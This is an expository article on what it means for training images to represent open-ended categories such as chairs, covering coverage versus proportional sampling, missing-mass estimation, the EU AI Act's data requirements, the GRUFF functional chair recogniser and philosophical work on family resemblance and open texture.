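# Representative training data for object recognition and the problem of covering open-ended categories

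## What it means for training images to represent a category

Object recognition is the task of naming the things in a picture. Nearly all computer programs that do it well learn from examples. Developers collect photographs, label each with the name of the object in it, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. These photographs, called the training data, cover a tiny part of what the program will be given once people start using it, and how well it works depends a good deal on how well that part represents the rest.

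A category is the kind of thing the system must name, such as chair or cup, and some categories are harder to represent than others. Steel bolts look much alike, but chairs can be made of oak, steel tube, cardboard or inflated plastic, and can have four legs, one leg or none. Designers also keep creating new ones. There is no complete list of chairs against which to check a set of training photographs.

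Machine-learning researchers long gave little attention to what it means for training images to represent a category. According to Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), scientists took good results on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, as a sign that a model would also do well on other recognition tasks. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros published experiments showing that this inference was unsafe.

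### How a classifier learns

Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on NN Generalization*, define a deep-learning image classifier as a mathematical function that maps images to classes. The classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a score for every category on a list, and its answer is the category with the highest score.

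Training sets the parameters. The program receives a picture labeled "chair" and computes its scores, and a formula turns them into a single number, the loss, which is large when "chair" scores badly against the other categories. An algorithm then works out which way to move each parameter to shrink the loss, and moves them all a little in that direction. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. No one supplies a definition of a chair. The classifier learns whatever patterns separated the chairs in the training pictures from the other things in those pictures. If every chair stood on a carpet, the carpet may be one of those patterns.

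An image-text model learns from pictures paired with text, and can match a new picture to a written label. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the model that made this approach popular, along with a new collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. In each training step, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, the program computes the similarity of every picture to every text in a batch of N pairs, which fills an N-by-N table. Training raises the N entries where the picture and text belong together and lowers all the others. In a batch of 1,000, each picture has one right text and 999 wrong ones.

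Such a model can then do zero-shot classification, which means labeling images with category names for which it received no task-specific training examples. The user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a chair" or "a photo of a stool". The text network produces an embedding for each phrase, and the picture gets the label whose embedding is most similar to its own. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the formula that turns similarities into probabilities. A label's probability is exp(s/τ) divided by the sum of exp(s/τ) over all the labels, where s is the similarity between a label and the picture and τ is a constant called the temperature. If a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "chair", 0.25 to "stool" and 0.20 to "ladder", and τ is 0.01, the three exponentials are e³⁰, e²⁵ and e²⁰, and "chair" gets a probability of 99.3%.

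A classifier whose only labels are chair, stool and ladder gives them probabilities that add up to one, whatever the picture shows, so it labels a photograph of a horse as one of the three. Researchers call a task closed-set when its designers assume that every input belongs to one of a fixed list of categories. A kitchen or a street is an open world, where inputs may belong to categories that nobody listed, and some systems for such settings can answer "none of these".

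"Zero-shot" is a slight overstatement. Nobody prepared chair examples for the task, but the 400 million internet pictures used for training include a great many chairs. There is still a question of what the training images contain, and it now concerns a collection that nobody has looked through instead of one that somebody put together by hand.

### Matching proportions and covering kinds

Statisticians usually call a sample representative if it contains each kind of case about as often as a stated target population does. Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of case, common or rare, that appear in the training data at all. A data set can match the population's proportions and still have poor coverage.

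Training images can represent a category by matching the proportions of its kinds or by including every kind, and a set that does one may fail to do the other. Suppose a city has a million chairs: 600,000 dining chairs, 250,000 office chairs, 149,990 armchairs, and 10 kneeling chairs, which have a sloping seat, a shin pad and no back. A photographer who takes 1,000 pictures in strict proportion will have 600 of dining chairs, 250 of office chairs and 150 of armchairs. The kneeling chairs' share is a hundredth of a picture, so they are left out. This sample matches the city's proportions almost exactly but covers only three of the four kinds. A set with 250 pictures of each kind would cover all four, but a quarter of its pictures would show kneeling chairs, which make up only 1 in 100,000 of the city's chairs.

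The missing kneeling chair is a coverage gap, a kind of case that occurs in use but is absent or nearly absent from the training data. It is also an edge case, an object or scene that is unusual for its category or lies near the category's boundary. Ordinary cases can be coverage gaps too. For example, a training set made of catalogue pictures may well lack a wooden dining chair photographed from behind.

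Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call the proportional idea the miniature and the coverage idea Noah's Ark. Of the 108 papers they reviewed that introduced new data sets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature. Ten papers simply asserted that their data were representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also tested how the choice affects a model that predicts income from California census records. A one-fifth sample in true proportions did practically as well as the full training data (a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912). A sample of the same size that favoured people in thinly populated regions of the data did worse overall, at 0.8321, but it reduced a measure of disparity between the predictions for White people and for Native Americans, who make up 0.9% of the records, from 0.24 to 0.16.

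Those numbers may not apply to photographs. A linear model with nine inputs has to compromise between groups, whereas a large network can represent both dining chairs and kneeling chairs, so covering both may involve less of a trade-off. A smaller disparity also doesn't necessarily mean better predictions for the rare group.

Some authors require more than a single example for coverage. *Explanatory Debiasing* defines coverage by a minimum number of samples for each subgroup, so in a medical data set with a minimum of 200, a subgroup with 150 patients is not covered. A minimum is reasonable, since one kneeling chair among a million pictures will hardly change the model's parameters. Requiring only one example is more lenient, and a data set that fails even that test has a real gap.

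Matching a population's proportions requires knowing them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that a sample cannot be shown to represent a population whose distribution is unknown. There is no equivalent of a census register for the views of chairs that a household robot will get. This may be partly why engineers prefer to think in terms of coverage. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, many of them in the car industry, and found that they judged representativeness by whether the data included the situations in which the system must behave safely.

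### How variation multiplies

Within-category variation refers to the differences in shape, material, position, lighting and setting among images that should have the same label. In images of chairs, some of these differences come from the chairs themselves, such as their design, material and colour. The rest come from the photographs, which vary in camera height and distance, light source, background, and whether another object, such as a table, hides part of the chair (researchers call this occlusion).

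Pictures of chairs can vary in eight factors: design, material, colour, viewpoint, distance, lighting, occlusion and background. If each factor has ten possible values, which is a low number for design, there are a hundred million (10⁸) combinations for this one category. A million chair pictures, each showing a different combination, would cover 1% of them. Adding a ninth factor with ten values would reduce that to 0.1%.

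The multiplication starts to bite well before anyone reaches eight factors. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) describes a turntable with 8 rotation angles, 11 cameras on an arch, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings. That comes to 1,320 images of one object in front of one background, and the object itself has not varied yet. At the far end, *Deep Nets* (2018) considers a graphics program that draws a single object from 13 parameters. With 1,000 values for each there are 10³⁹ different images, while a person sees roughly 10⁹ in a year. (Other ways of counting possible images give very different totals.)

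One objection is that a learner doesn't need to see every combination. A child who knows stools and the colour red will recognise a red stool. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied when image networks can do the same. They used simple pictures with two labelled factors, such as shape and colour. Each factor had n possible values, giving n × n combinations. They trained the networks on only k combinations for each value and tested them on the rest.

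Uselis and colleagues proved that two cells per value are enough if the network's internal representation is additive, meaning that the vector for "red stool" is the sum of the vectors for "red" and "stool". With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would then be enough to cover the rest. The 10⁸ chair pictures above would likewise need only 80 component vectors, ten for each factor.

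So the hundred million is an upper limit on the work, and possibly a very loose one. But the additive structure appeared only in networks whose training data were already highly varied, and more pictures of the same combinations did not produce it. Large ready-made models, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but still made errors. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports similar evidence for programs that generate images. With the number of training images fixed, a wider range of combinations raised accuracy on new combinations, while more images per combination did not.

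Actual data sets contain little of this variety. In LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with text, most of the noun-adjective pairs that Uselis and colleagues charted never occur. Their examples of rare or absent pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple". *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that in CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, 53.9% of the pairings of a class with a visual concept have no training example. This figure overstates the gaps that matter, because some of the missing pairings, such as a crow with a yellow breast, don't exist in nature.

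Recombination is also limited to new pairings of familiar values, and better structure cannot remove this limit. A kneeling chair is a new value of "design", so recombination cannot produce it unless the network happens to represent designs through parts it already knows.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

How many pictures does it take to catch a rare kind? Let p be its frequency in the population, and suppose that each picture is an independent random draw. One picture misses the kind with probability 1 − p, and n pictures all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The kind therefore appears at least once with probability

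1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability p that a picture shows a kneeling chair is 1/100,000. The chance of getting at least one is about 1% with 1,000 pictures and 9.5% with 10,000. A set of 100,000 pictures contains one kneeling chair on average, but the chance that it contains any is only about 63%. The photographer needs about 300,000 pictures for a 95% chance.

Missing any single rare design hardly matters, but there are many of them. A long tail is a large set of kinds that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what occurs. Suppose there are 10,000 unusual chair designs, each with a frequency of 1/100,000, so that together they account for a tenth of all chairs. After 100,000 pictures, about 3,700 of these designs are still missing, and they account for 3.7% of all chairs. This 3.7% is the missing mass, the probability that the next case drawn is of a kind not yet seen in the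 sample.

In that example the frequencies were given. In practice nobody knows them, which makes it surprising that anyone can estimate the missing mass from the sample alone. The method bears the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and it consists of one division:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases in the sample).

If a collection of 10,000 chair pictures contains 800 designs that appear exactly once, an estimated 800/10,000, or 8%, of further chairs will have a design that the collection lacks.

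The estimate works because any of the 10,000 pictures can stand in for the next chair. A picture drawn at random has a design missing from the other 9,999 if and only if it is one of the 800 whose design appears once, and the chance of that is 8%. We can check the estimate against the long-tail example, where the true answer is known to be 3.7%. About 3,700 of the rare designs would appear exactly once in 100,000 pictures, and 3,700/100,000 is also 3.7%.

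The estimate depends on what people decide to count as a kind. Sorting the 10,000 chairs into "with arms" and "without arms" leaves no kind that appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. Treating every scratch as a new design makes every chair unique, so the estimate is 100%. The estimate also applies only to attributes that somebody thought to sort by. Tsotsos and Luo imagine a large collection of objects in natural scenes where the light source is always in the same position, which a count of designs would not reveal. They say that no learning method can determine in advance how many attributes define a domain.

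Both formulas also assume that the sample is a fair draw from the population. The way data is collected can violate that assumption, and collecting more data the same way may not help. One practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues worked with crash data recorded by vehicles, but the most violent crashes destroy the recorder. The practitioner said that a team could study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood crashes while lacking the most important tenth, which accounts for 95% of the fatal accidents. The effective p for those crashes is zero, so 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is zero for every n.

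Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass is not enough to predict how well the classifier will handle unseen kinds. Suppose it is right about 95% of the chairs whose designs were in the collection, and 8% of the chairs it meets have new designs. Its overall accuracy is 95.4% if it gets all the new ones right and 87.4% if it gets them all wrong. The actual figure depends on how much the new designs resemble the old ones in the features the network has learned, which can't be determined by counting, so the classifier has to be tested on chairs with new designs.

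### Why guarantees assume a single population

Machine-learning theory can bound a classifier's error on images outside its training set. The simplest bound uses a test set of m labelled images that played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, the classifier's true error rate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of its error rate on the test set, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 test images and a δ of 5%, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. Tsotsos and Luo describe other bounds, based on the number of training examples, under which the error on new examples is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. These bounds require the new examples to come "from the same distribution" as the training examples, and the test-set bound holds only for the population that supplied the test images.

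The condition is there because an error rate is an average over kinds of case, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary chairs and every kneeling chair, its error rate in the city of a million chairs is 2.001%, and a test set drawn from the city will estimate that rate quite accurately. In a shop for people with back pain, where half the stock is kneeling chairs, the same classifier has an error rate of 51%. The guarantee was correct, but it applied only to the city. A difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift. A change in the mix is enough to produce one, even if no new kind of object appears.

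An average error rate can also be the wrong thing to guarantee. *Deep Nets* argues that for self-driving cars or cancer diagnosis, testers should look for the worst cases, as engineers do when they search an aeroplane for weak points. Misclassifying the kneeling chair adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the error rate in the city, and missing an equally rare tumour would add just as little, though that mistake could be far more serious.

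### "Sufficiently representative" in the EU AI Act

European law now makes a demand of this kind for high-risk AI systems. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose", according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The article does not quantify "sufficiently". It accommodates both ideas of representation, since the data must have appropriate statistical properties, and developers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Most chair recognisers would be exempt because they are not high-risk systems, for which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as robot-assisted surgery and the sorting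 of job applications. The duty does not apply yet. For stand-alone uses such as employment and education, the original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

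## A 1991 program that recognised chairs by rule

A programmer who could define what makes something a chair would not need a representative sample of chairs. In 1991 Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer, computer scientists at the University of South Florida, published a program that used such a definition. GRUFF, short for Generic Representation Using Form and Function, took an object's three-dimensional shape and determined whether a person could sit on it. Bowyer writes in *Object Recognition Based on Functionality*, a list of the group's papers, that GRUFF was, as far as its makers knew, the first working system to recognise 3D objects from a purely functional definition of a category.

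### Why Stark and Bowyer gave up stored shapes

Many recognition programs of the time compared their input with stored geometric models, often exact ones such as those produced by computer-aided design (CAD) software. This works well in a factory that handles twenty known parts. To recognise chairs this way, a program needs a model for every design, and in the worst case it must compare its input with all of them. Models with adjustable dimensions help a little, since one model with a variable leg length can represent many dining chairs. But adjusting the leg length cannot turn a four-legged chair into one on a pedestal, and Stark and Bowyer thought it impossible to anticipate every variation within a category.

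Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, had already made a similar argument about cups. Winston, Binford and colleagues (1982), in *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents*, wrote that it is "too hard to tell vision systems what things look like" and easier to say what things are for. Cups can have infinitely many shapes, but one functional description may fit them all. Woods, Cook and colleagues, in *Learning Membership Functions in a Function-Based Object Recognition System*, a 1995 paper from the GRUFF group, describe a cup as something that can hold liquid, stands stably, can be lifted and can be drunk from. (The paper cones beside some water coolers do not stand up, so even this short definition has trouble with an edge case.)

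The approach works only if an object's shape reveals its function, so Stark and Bowyer limited it to man-made objects that meet this condition, such as furniture, hand tools and utensils. It would not work for a memory stick, whose shape does not show that it stores data.

### Five primitives and four kinds of chair

GRUFF's input was a list of corner points and the flat faces that join them, in real units, so a doll's-house chair could fail for being too small. The program examined this shape with five procedures, which Stark and Bowyer called knowledge primitives:

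- Relative orientation measures the angle between two surfaces. A seat should be roughly parallel to the ground, while the back of a lounge chair may lean at a wide range of angles to the seat.
- Dimensions compares a width, depth, area or height with a permitted range.
- Stability tests whether the object stays standing, both empty and with a person's weight at various points on the seat.
- Proximity checks where surfaces lie relative to each other. A back support must be close to the seat, above it and roughly centred on it.
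- Clearance looks for obstructions. A seat needs free space above it for the sitter's torso and in front of it for the legs.

The permitted ranges came from published summaries of ergonomic research. Stark and Bowyer combined the primitives into definitions of four subcategories: the conventional chair, the Balans chair, the lounge chair and the highchair. A conventional chair needs only a surface to sit on and stable support, so a stool qualifies. Adding back support makes it a straight-back chair, and adding arm support as well makes it an armchair.

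A Balans chair is a kneeling chair, the rare design that random photographs are likely to miss. Stark and Bowyer knew that kneeling chairs existed, so they were able to write a definition that covered them, with two special requirements, a seat rest and a knee support. All four definitions require the object to stand stably on the ground, so a wicker chair that hangs from a ceiling hook would fail all of them. A set of definitions can have coverage gaps too, though each definition covers far more objects than a photograph does.

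### How the program analysed an armchair

Stark and Bowyer traced GRUFF's analysis of one simple armchair. The program began by listing every part of the shape that might serve a function: each face, each group of faces lying in nearly the same plane, and each solid block it could divide the shape into. It also computed the centre of mass.

The program then looked for a seat. It kept the surfaces with a suitable width, depth and area, which were the top of the seat, its underside and the back. For each, it worked out how to turn the chair so that the surface lay parallel to the ground, and how high the surface would then be. It rejected the back because nothing could hold that surface at sitting height with the chair on its back. Both sides of the seat were at a suitable height and had enough clear space above and in front.

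GRUFF then tested whether the turned chair would be stable. It found the chair's lowest points, which would touch the floor, and required at least three that were not in a straight line. It drew the smallest convex outline around these points and checked that a vertical line from the centre of mass fell inside it. Then it repeated the check with a sitter's weight added at different places on the seat, which shifts the centre of mass. The underside failed this test, so only one surface in one orientation remained, and GRUFF classified the object as a conventional chair.

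The program next searched for a surface roughly at right angles to the seat, close to it, centred and unobstructed, and labelled the one it found as the back support. It then found a pair of surfaces parallel to the seat, one on each side with clear space above, and labelled them as arms. It also tried the other three subcategories, all of which scored zero. It output the name "armchair" with a score, and labelled each part of the chair with its function. A present-day classifier also gives a label and a score, but usually does not identify which part is the seat.

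### Degrees of membership

No exact height separates seats from things that are too low to sit on. GRUFF therefore gave each measurement a score between 0 and 1. Woods and colleagues describe the scoring function, which has the shape of a trapezoid and four parameters, z₁, n₁, n₂ and z₂. For a measurement x, the score is

- 0 if x is below z₁ or above z₂;
- (x − z₁)/(n₁ − z₁) if x lies between z₁ and n₁;
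- 1 if x lies between n₁ and n₂;
- (z₂ − x)/(z₂ − n₂) if x lies between n₂ and z₂.

Woods and colleagues give GRUFF's parameters for seat height as 0.275, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 metres. A seat from 0.4 to 0.6 metres high gets the full score, and one lower than 0.275 metres gets zero. The parameters for seat area are 0.0576, 0.135, 0.22 and 0.5467 square metres.

A low stool might be 0.32 metres high, with a seat 0.35 metres square. These measurements are illustrative, but the ranges used to score them are GRUFF's. The stool's height scores (0.32 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.275) = 0.36. Its seat area is 0.1225 square metres, which scores (0.1225 − 0.0576)/(0.135 − 0.0576) = 0.84. The seat is a single unbroken board and the stool is stable and unobstructed, so every other condition scores 1.

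A conventional chair must meet all the conditions, and GRUFF combined their scores by multiplying them. The stool therefore scores 0.36 × 0.84 = 0.30. Any zero makes the product zero, which suits necessary conditions, since a perfect seat is useless on an object that falls over. But multiplication also heavily reduces the score of an object that falls slightly short on several conditions, as six scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.53.

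Subcategories follow a different rule. If the extra feature scores a and the parent category scores b, the subcategory scores a + b − ab. If the low stool gets a backrest that scores 0.5, it scores 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.65 as a straight-back chair, more than double its 0.30 as a conventional chair. GRUFF chose the label with the highest score, so this rule favoured the most specific name that fitted.

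Oddly, the rule gives the stool with a perfect backrest a score of 1 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 1, making it a flawless straight-back chair even though its seat is just as low as before. The formula allows for a minimum score on the extra feature, but that would not help because the weakness is in the seat.

### The test on 101 shapes

Stark and Bowyer tested GRUFF on 101 shapes that several people had drawn on a computer. The designers marked each shape as a chair or a non-chair by intuition. GRUFF accepted 37 of the 38 shapes marked as chairs and 17 of the 63 marked as non-chairs.

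The program missed one chair because it could find no continuous surface with the width and depth of a seat. Stark and Bowyer had used a continuous surface as a sign that something would hold a person up. The sign is good but imperfect, because a few well-spaced straps can also hold a person up.

All 17 non-chairs that GRUFF accepted had some orientation in which they offered a stable surface at sitting height, and some also offered back support. One was a trash can, which GRUFF accepted because its bottom could serve as a seat when the can was upside down.

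Whether these 17 answers are errors depends on what the program is supposed to recognise. If it should recognise what a person would call a chair, GRUFF was right about 83 of the 101 shapes, or 82%. If it should recognise anything a person could sit on, the 17 answers are also correct and the figure rises to 99%. A robot finding a seat for someone who feels faint should accept the upturned trash can, but one bringing the chairs in from the garden should leave it where it is.

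Stark and Bowyer had set out to recognise the category "chair", so it seems fair to hold the program to the designers' labels. By that standard the definition is too broad. Better thresholds would not fix it, since plenty of crates and low tables are the right size to sit on but were not made for sitting, and an object's shape often doesn't show what it was made for. GRUFF could have rejected the trash can by considering only the upright position, but it had no information about which way up an object belonged, so it would then also have rejected an armchair lying on its side.

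A definition by use can also leave out things that people call chairs. Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, took 100 computer models labelled "chair" from a standard collection and asked volunteers whether a person could sit on them. Two failed the test, one because it had no seat and the other because it had only two legs. Wu and colleagues reclassified both as non-chairs, as their functional definition required, but a person would probably still call the one without a seat a broken chair. People's use of the word follows neither shape nor function strictly, as philosophers and psychologists have also found.

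The 101 shapes were not a sample from any population, so the rate at which GRUFF accepted non-chairs, 17 in 63, cannot be applied to a house. At that rate, GRUFF would mistake about 54 objects for chairs in a house with 10 chairs and 200 other objects. The true number could be much lower, since spoons and curtains are easier to reject than crates. Woods and colleagues also report that GRUFF's designers had refined the scoring functions by hand to give the best results over a large set of example shapes. If that set overlapped with the 101, the program had an advantage that it would not have with new objects. Even if it didn't, GRUFF's scoring still depended partly on examples.

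The same problem came back when the group extended the program to furniture in general. Stark and Bowyer (1992), in *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition*, tested it on more than 250 objects, and the results again largely agreed with human judgement. The biggest disagreements were over objects that people would not call by the name of any category in the program, but that could serve as a member of one in some novel orientation. Stark and Bowyer attributed this to the purely functional definition. The extension also supported their hope that a small number of primitives could cover many categories. A 1994 version, GRUFF-3, needed only one more primitive, enclosure, to recognise dishes as well.

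### Learning the thresholds from examples

Setting four numbers for every measurement of every category is tedious. Woods and colleagues built OMLET, an addition to GRUFF that learned the numbers from examples. The rules stayed fixed, so a conventional chair still needed a seat and stable support. Each training example was a shape with a target score, and OMLET adjusted the trapezoids until the program's scores came close to the targets.

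When a score is wrong, it is hard to tell which trapezoid caused the error. Suppose two conditions score 0.612 and 0.571, which multiply to 0.35, and the target is 0.6. OMLET raises both by the same amount until their product is right, which gives 0.795 and 0.754. Each new score becomes a point that the corresponding trapezoid should pass through. After going through all the examples, OMLET fits straight lines to these points to get new sloping sides. It runs this whole process 1,000 times. It learns the conventional chair first, freezes those numbers and then learns the back support, so that errors in the score for the back cannot distort the seat.

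With more than 20 training examples, OMLET's scores for new chairs were within about 1% of the targets. It recovered the height range almost exactly, as 0.275, 0.400002, 0.6 and 1.10009 metres. GRUFF had produced the target scores, so OMLET was rediscovering numbers that somebody had already chosen. The result shows that the method works, but not that those numbers describe chairs accurately.

In a second test, Woods and colleagues had 32 students rate how well each of 37 real objects could serve as a chair. OMLET predicted each object's rating after training on the other 36. Its average error for conventional chairs was about 7 percentage points, while the students' ratings of an object had a standard deviation of about 12. The students gave an upturned trash can a score of about 0.5, but they had been asked whether the shape could be used as a chair, not whether they would call it one.

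OMLET again depended on examples, which a written definition was supposed to avoid. Woods and colleagues note in their introduction that a learning system's performance depends partly on how accurately its examples represent the objects it will encounter. They compared two training sets of similar size, one of "good" chairs and one of "bad" chairs with target scores below 0.6. When OMLET trained on good chairs and predicted the score of a good chair left out of training, the average error was 0.0001. The same procedure with bad chairs gave an average error of 0.1869.

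The product rule explains much of this. If two scores multiply to 0.9, both must be at least 0.9, so there is little doubt about either. If they multiply to 0.1, each could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so OMLET's even split of the blame is likely to be wrong.

More surprisingly, when Woods and colleagues trained OMLET on good chairs and tested it on bad ones, the average error was only 0.013. Training on bad chairs and testing on good ones gave 0.242. The good chairs were a better guide to bad chairs than other bad chairs were, even though they were statistically unrepresentative of them. OMLET could do this because, unlike a neural network that learns from pixels, it had the form of the answer built in. A few points on the sloping side of a trapezoid determine a straight line, which continues down to zero through heights and areas that no training chair had.

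That advantage has limits. One bad chair, with an error of 0.5, accounted for most of the 0.013. OMLET also sets no upper limit on a measurement if it has learned part of the ideal range and no training example lies above that part. A training set without any seats that are too high could therefore lead it to rate a surface two metres up as highly as one at knee height.

Cups needed more examples than chairs because their definition has 17 ranges to learn, against three for the conventional chair. For cups, Woods and colleagues used randomly generated measurements instead of real shapes. With more than 150 examples, the average error was about 4%. In a comparison that matched the number and quality of the examples, the error was about 8% for 78 cups and less than 1% for 78 chairs. Increasing the number of cups to 200 reduced their error to 2.3%.

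### From ideal shapes to photographs

None of these experiments tested recognition from photographs. GRUFF received perfect, complete shapes from a design program, including the faces at the back. In 1995 Woods and colleagues wrote that reliably extracting accurate shapes from ordinary images was beyond the state of the art. A later version of GRUFF used range images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a brightness, but a single range image still lacks the far side of the object. The 37 correct chairs are therefore evidence about the definition, but not about whether a program could apply it to a picture of a kitchen.

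In 2011, Grabner, Gall and Van Gool also used function to recognise chairs, but as a cue alongside appearance rather than the sole basis for the category. Their detector, proposed in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, simulates a person sitting in various places in a 3D scene.

Wu and colleagues replaced GRUFF's geometric tests with a physics simulation. Their program drops a virtual object on the floor to find the positions in which it comes to rest, then drops a jointed human figure onto it 54 times in each position and checks whether the figure ends up sitting. It used 30 chairs to set its thresholds. On 300 models in random orientations, it was right 97.0% of the time, while two neural networks trained on thousands of models to judge by appearance scored 83.0% and 86.3%. With every object upright, as in their training data, the networks did better than the simulation, reaching about 99%.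 As with the trash can, the program mistook some other objects for chairs. It accepted a TV stand because the figure could lean back on an open door, and a radio because the antenna served as a backrest.

By 2026 programs could infer uses directly from images. In *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adapted the image-text model CLIP to judge whether an object had a given use for a robot, such as being "movable" or "supportable". For each use, their system takes the embeddings of a word and its opposite, draws a line between them and checks which end the image is nearer to. When both the use and the kind of object were in its training data, it was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. Its accuracy fell only to 86.3% on new kinds of object.

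The system's accuracy fell to about 60% on new uses, well below GPT-5.4's 83% to 85%. Defining things by use had let the system handle objects missing from its training set, but it now needed examples of the uses, though not many. When Siva and colleagues held back one use at a time in a separate test, 16 labelled examples raised average accuracy on the missing use from about 70% to over 92%.

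## Borderline chairs and cups: how people apply everyday categories

GRUFF's definition of a chair was too broad because it included an upturned trash can. That doesn't settle whether a better definition was available, a question philosophers have argued about for decades. Since the 1970s, psychologists and linguists have also measured how people apply words like "chair" and "cup".

### Definitions and family resemblance

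According to the classical view of concepts, the meaning of a word is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Jurafsky and Matsumoto (2017), in *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning*, use the square as an example. A square must have four sides, but four sides are not sufficient, since a kite also has four. The conditions are sufficient if the figure must also be flat and closed, with straight sides of equal length and equal angles. Every figure either meets these conditions or doesn't, so no square is more of a square than another.

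Some men fit the definition of "bachelor", an unmarried adult man, but it sounds odd to call them bachelors. Two examples from Jurafsky and Matsumoto are a monk and Victor, who has lived happily with his girlfriend for 30 years without marrying her.

By this standard GRUFF's conditions were not sufficient, since the trash can met them all. A seat may not even be necessary, if a chair that has lost its seat is still a chair. Adding the condition "made for sitting on" would exclude the trash can, but it would also exclude a doll's-house chair and still include saddles, swings and church pews. Repeated failure doesn't prove that no correct definition exists, but it does raise the question of how people apply the category so well without knowing one.

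Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a word can work well even if the things it applies to share no single feature. His example was games. Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has only one player, and a child throwing a ball at a wall can't win or lose. Games are linked by many overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein called family resemblances because build, eye colour and gait overlap among relatives in the same way.

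Chairs fit this picture only partly. A dining chair has legs, a back and a hard seat. A kneeling chair has the legs and the hard seat but no back, and an inflatable armchair has only the back, so those two share none of the three features. A person can sit on all three chairs, so they do have a feature in common, but a person can also sit on a trash can. There seems to be no feature that all chairs have and nothing else does.

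GRUFF handled some of the variety by listing four kinds of chair. Wittgenstein thought it mere wordplay to say that what a category's members have in common is a list of alternatives, but this needn't worry a programmer, since a program can check such a list. The list becomes incomplete, though, when someone makes a chair of another kind, such as a wicker chair that hangs from the ceiling.

In section 80 Wittgenstein imagines a stranger case. Someone sees a chair and walks over to fetch it, and it disappears. A few moments later it is back, and people can touch it. Then it seems to disappear again, which leaves it unclear whether it was a chair or an illusion. Wittgenstein asks whether we have "rules ready for such cases", and whether we miss them when we use the word "chair". We have no such rules and don't miss them. On this view the lack of a rule is no defect in the word, because it works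 in the circumstances that normally arise. People who meet an unusual case can also stop and discuss what to call the thing, which a closed-set classifier can't do.

### Open texture and vagueness

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who had seen drafts of Wittgenstein's book, introduced the term "open texture" for this phenomenon in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann's example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life after dying. It could be called a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Further study of the animal might not settle the question, because nobody has ever decided what to call such a creature.

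Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can remedy with a more exact rule. "Tall" is vague, but Shapiro and Roberts point out that we could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. The minimum height of a chair's seat is vague in the same way, and a rule such as "at least 30 centimetres" would settle it, though rather arbitrarily.

Leg braces that lock at the knee let a factory worker sit down anywhere without a seat. The height rule can't settle whether the locked braces are a chair, because there is no seat to measure. People can make a new ruling about leg braces, and Waismann would not have denied this, but they can't make all such rulings beforehand because they can't foresee every case that will need one.

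Technology also produces real borderline cases. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn on the word "mother", whose meaning became uncertain once one woman could supply the egg and another carry the child. They say speakers can then decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word have a wider and a narrower sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these changes may make old image labels wrong, even though the pictures haven't changed.

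Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann took a key example from Wittgenstein and handled the idea less precisely. He says Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. This criticism seems fair, since Waismann introduces the giant cat by asking whether he can be "absolutely certain" that there is a cat next door, which is a different question from whether the word "cat" applies. Ben-Yami also rejects Waismann's views that open texture is the possibility of vagueness and that vagueness is a fluctuating use of a word.

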